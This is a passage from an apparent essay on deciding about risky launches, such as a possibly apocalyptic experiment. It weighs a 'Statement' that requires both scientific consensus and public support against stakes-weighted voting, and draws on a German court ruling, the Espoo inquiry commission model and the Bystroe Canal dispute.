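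This avoids several problems with stakes-weighting. Nobody has to calculate Ana's stake, and she gains nothing by exaggerating her estimate, because her opinion counts once however frightened she is. Her protection comes from the burden of proof instead of extra votes. The German court reasoned similarly when it required science to rule out an apocalypse in practice, although it accepted the government's reading of the science and didn't require public approval.

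Ben could object that the Statement favours holding back from the start. If a launch would bring large benefits, waiting for two kinds of agreement would delay them, and the people who would lose most from the delay get no extra say. The ten patients, for example, would count for no more than anyone else when officials measured public support.

The Statement also sets no figures for "broad" or "strong", and it doesn't specify which public has to agree. Somebody would have to decide both, which brings back the regress over who chooses the rule. An inquiry commission on the Espoo model could at least judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, since both sides would appoint experts to it. But its opinion would need more force than the one on the Bystroe Canal, where dredging continued even though all three experts agreed.
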